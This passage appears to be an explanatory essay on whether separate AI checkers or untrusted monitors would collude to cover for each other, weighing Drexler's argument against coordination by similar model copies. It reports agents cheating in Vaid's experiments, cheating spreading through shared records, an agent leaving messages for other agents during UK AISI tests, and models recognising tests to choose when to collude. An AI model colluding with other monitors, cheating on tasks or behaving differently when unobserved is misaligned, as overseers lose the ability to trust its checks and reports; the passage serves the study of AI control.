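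Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about using very capable AI safely, argues that separate systems with limited information and differing roles need not collude. To cover for a claimant, a checker has to notice an opportunity, have the same goal as the claimant, and predict that other checkers won't expose it. A developer can make each condition less likely by showing every checker only part of the work, rewarding some for finding flaws in others' results, and giving checkers no memory of earlier jobs.

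Capable, similar AI systems may coordinate without communicating. Two copies of a model, for example, could follow the same rule or recognise each other's work. Human players in a study by Gao and colleagues settled on "gummy bears" without talking, and copies of one model have much more in common than those players did.

The benefit of using several checkers depends largely on whether they decide independently. If three independent checkers would each cover for a claimant 30% of the time, all three would do so only 2.7% of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, all three would do so 30% of the time, and adding more copies wouldn't help. Drexler's case is therefore more persuasive for a varied group of systems than for many copies of the best one.

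Vaid's reviewer experiment supports Drexler's point about roles. The reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet other agents running the same model often cheated after seeing the same code. Changing the model's role was enough to make it enforce a rule it often broke, although the reviewer had no incentive to let cheats through. The low favouritism scores of some Claude models also support Drexler's case. So does the spread of cheating through shared records, which suggests that limiting what agents see can limit what they copy.

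Models are getting better at recognizing tests, which supports the reply, because a checker that can tell when nobody is testing it can choose when to collude. The agent that left messages for others during UK AISI's tests is evidence that models may want to cooperate, but it communicated to do so, and a developer can try to block communication. Vaid's first-round result is closer to what the reply describes. A third of the agents cheated before they could see any teammate's work, because they had all read the same sentence. They had no joint plan, but monitors that respond alike to the same instruction could approve the same bad work.

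Untrusted monitors may be worth using before this dispute is settled, since a 2026 AI control study found that basic schemes with them reduce risk more than trusted monitors alone do. The study also identified at least five unsolved obstacles to a full safety argument.
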